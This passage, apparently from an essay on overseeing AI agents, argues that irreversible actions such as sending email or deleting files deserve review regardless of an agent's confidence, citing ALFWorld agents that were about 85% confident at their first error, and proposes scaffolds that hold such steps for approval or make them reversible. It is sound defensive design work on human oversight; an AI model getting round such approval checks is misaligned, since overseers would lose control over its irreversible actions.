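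In the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, agents mostly searched and read pages, so they could easily abandon a bad idea. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file may be unable to undo it. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether to check such an action, because even a small chance of error can be too large, and the agents in ALFWorld were about 85% confident when they made their first error.

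Irreversible steps are often easier to recognise than uncertain ones, because irreversibility depends on the type of action rather than the model's state. A scaffold can hold every payment, deletion or outgoing message for approval without estimating how sure the agent is. It can also make some of these steps reversible, for example by keeping a backup or delaying an email for ten minutes. Reviewers can then use their remaining time on steps that are both uncertain and hard to repair.
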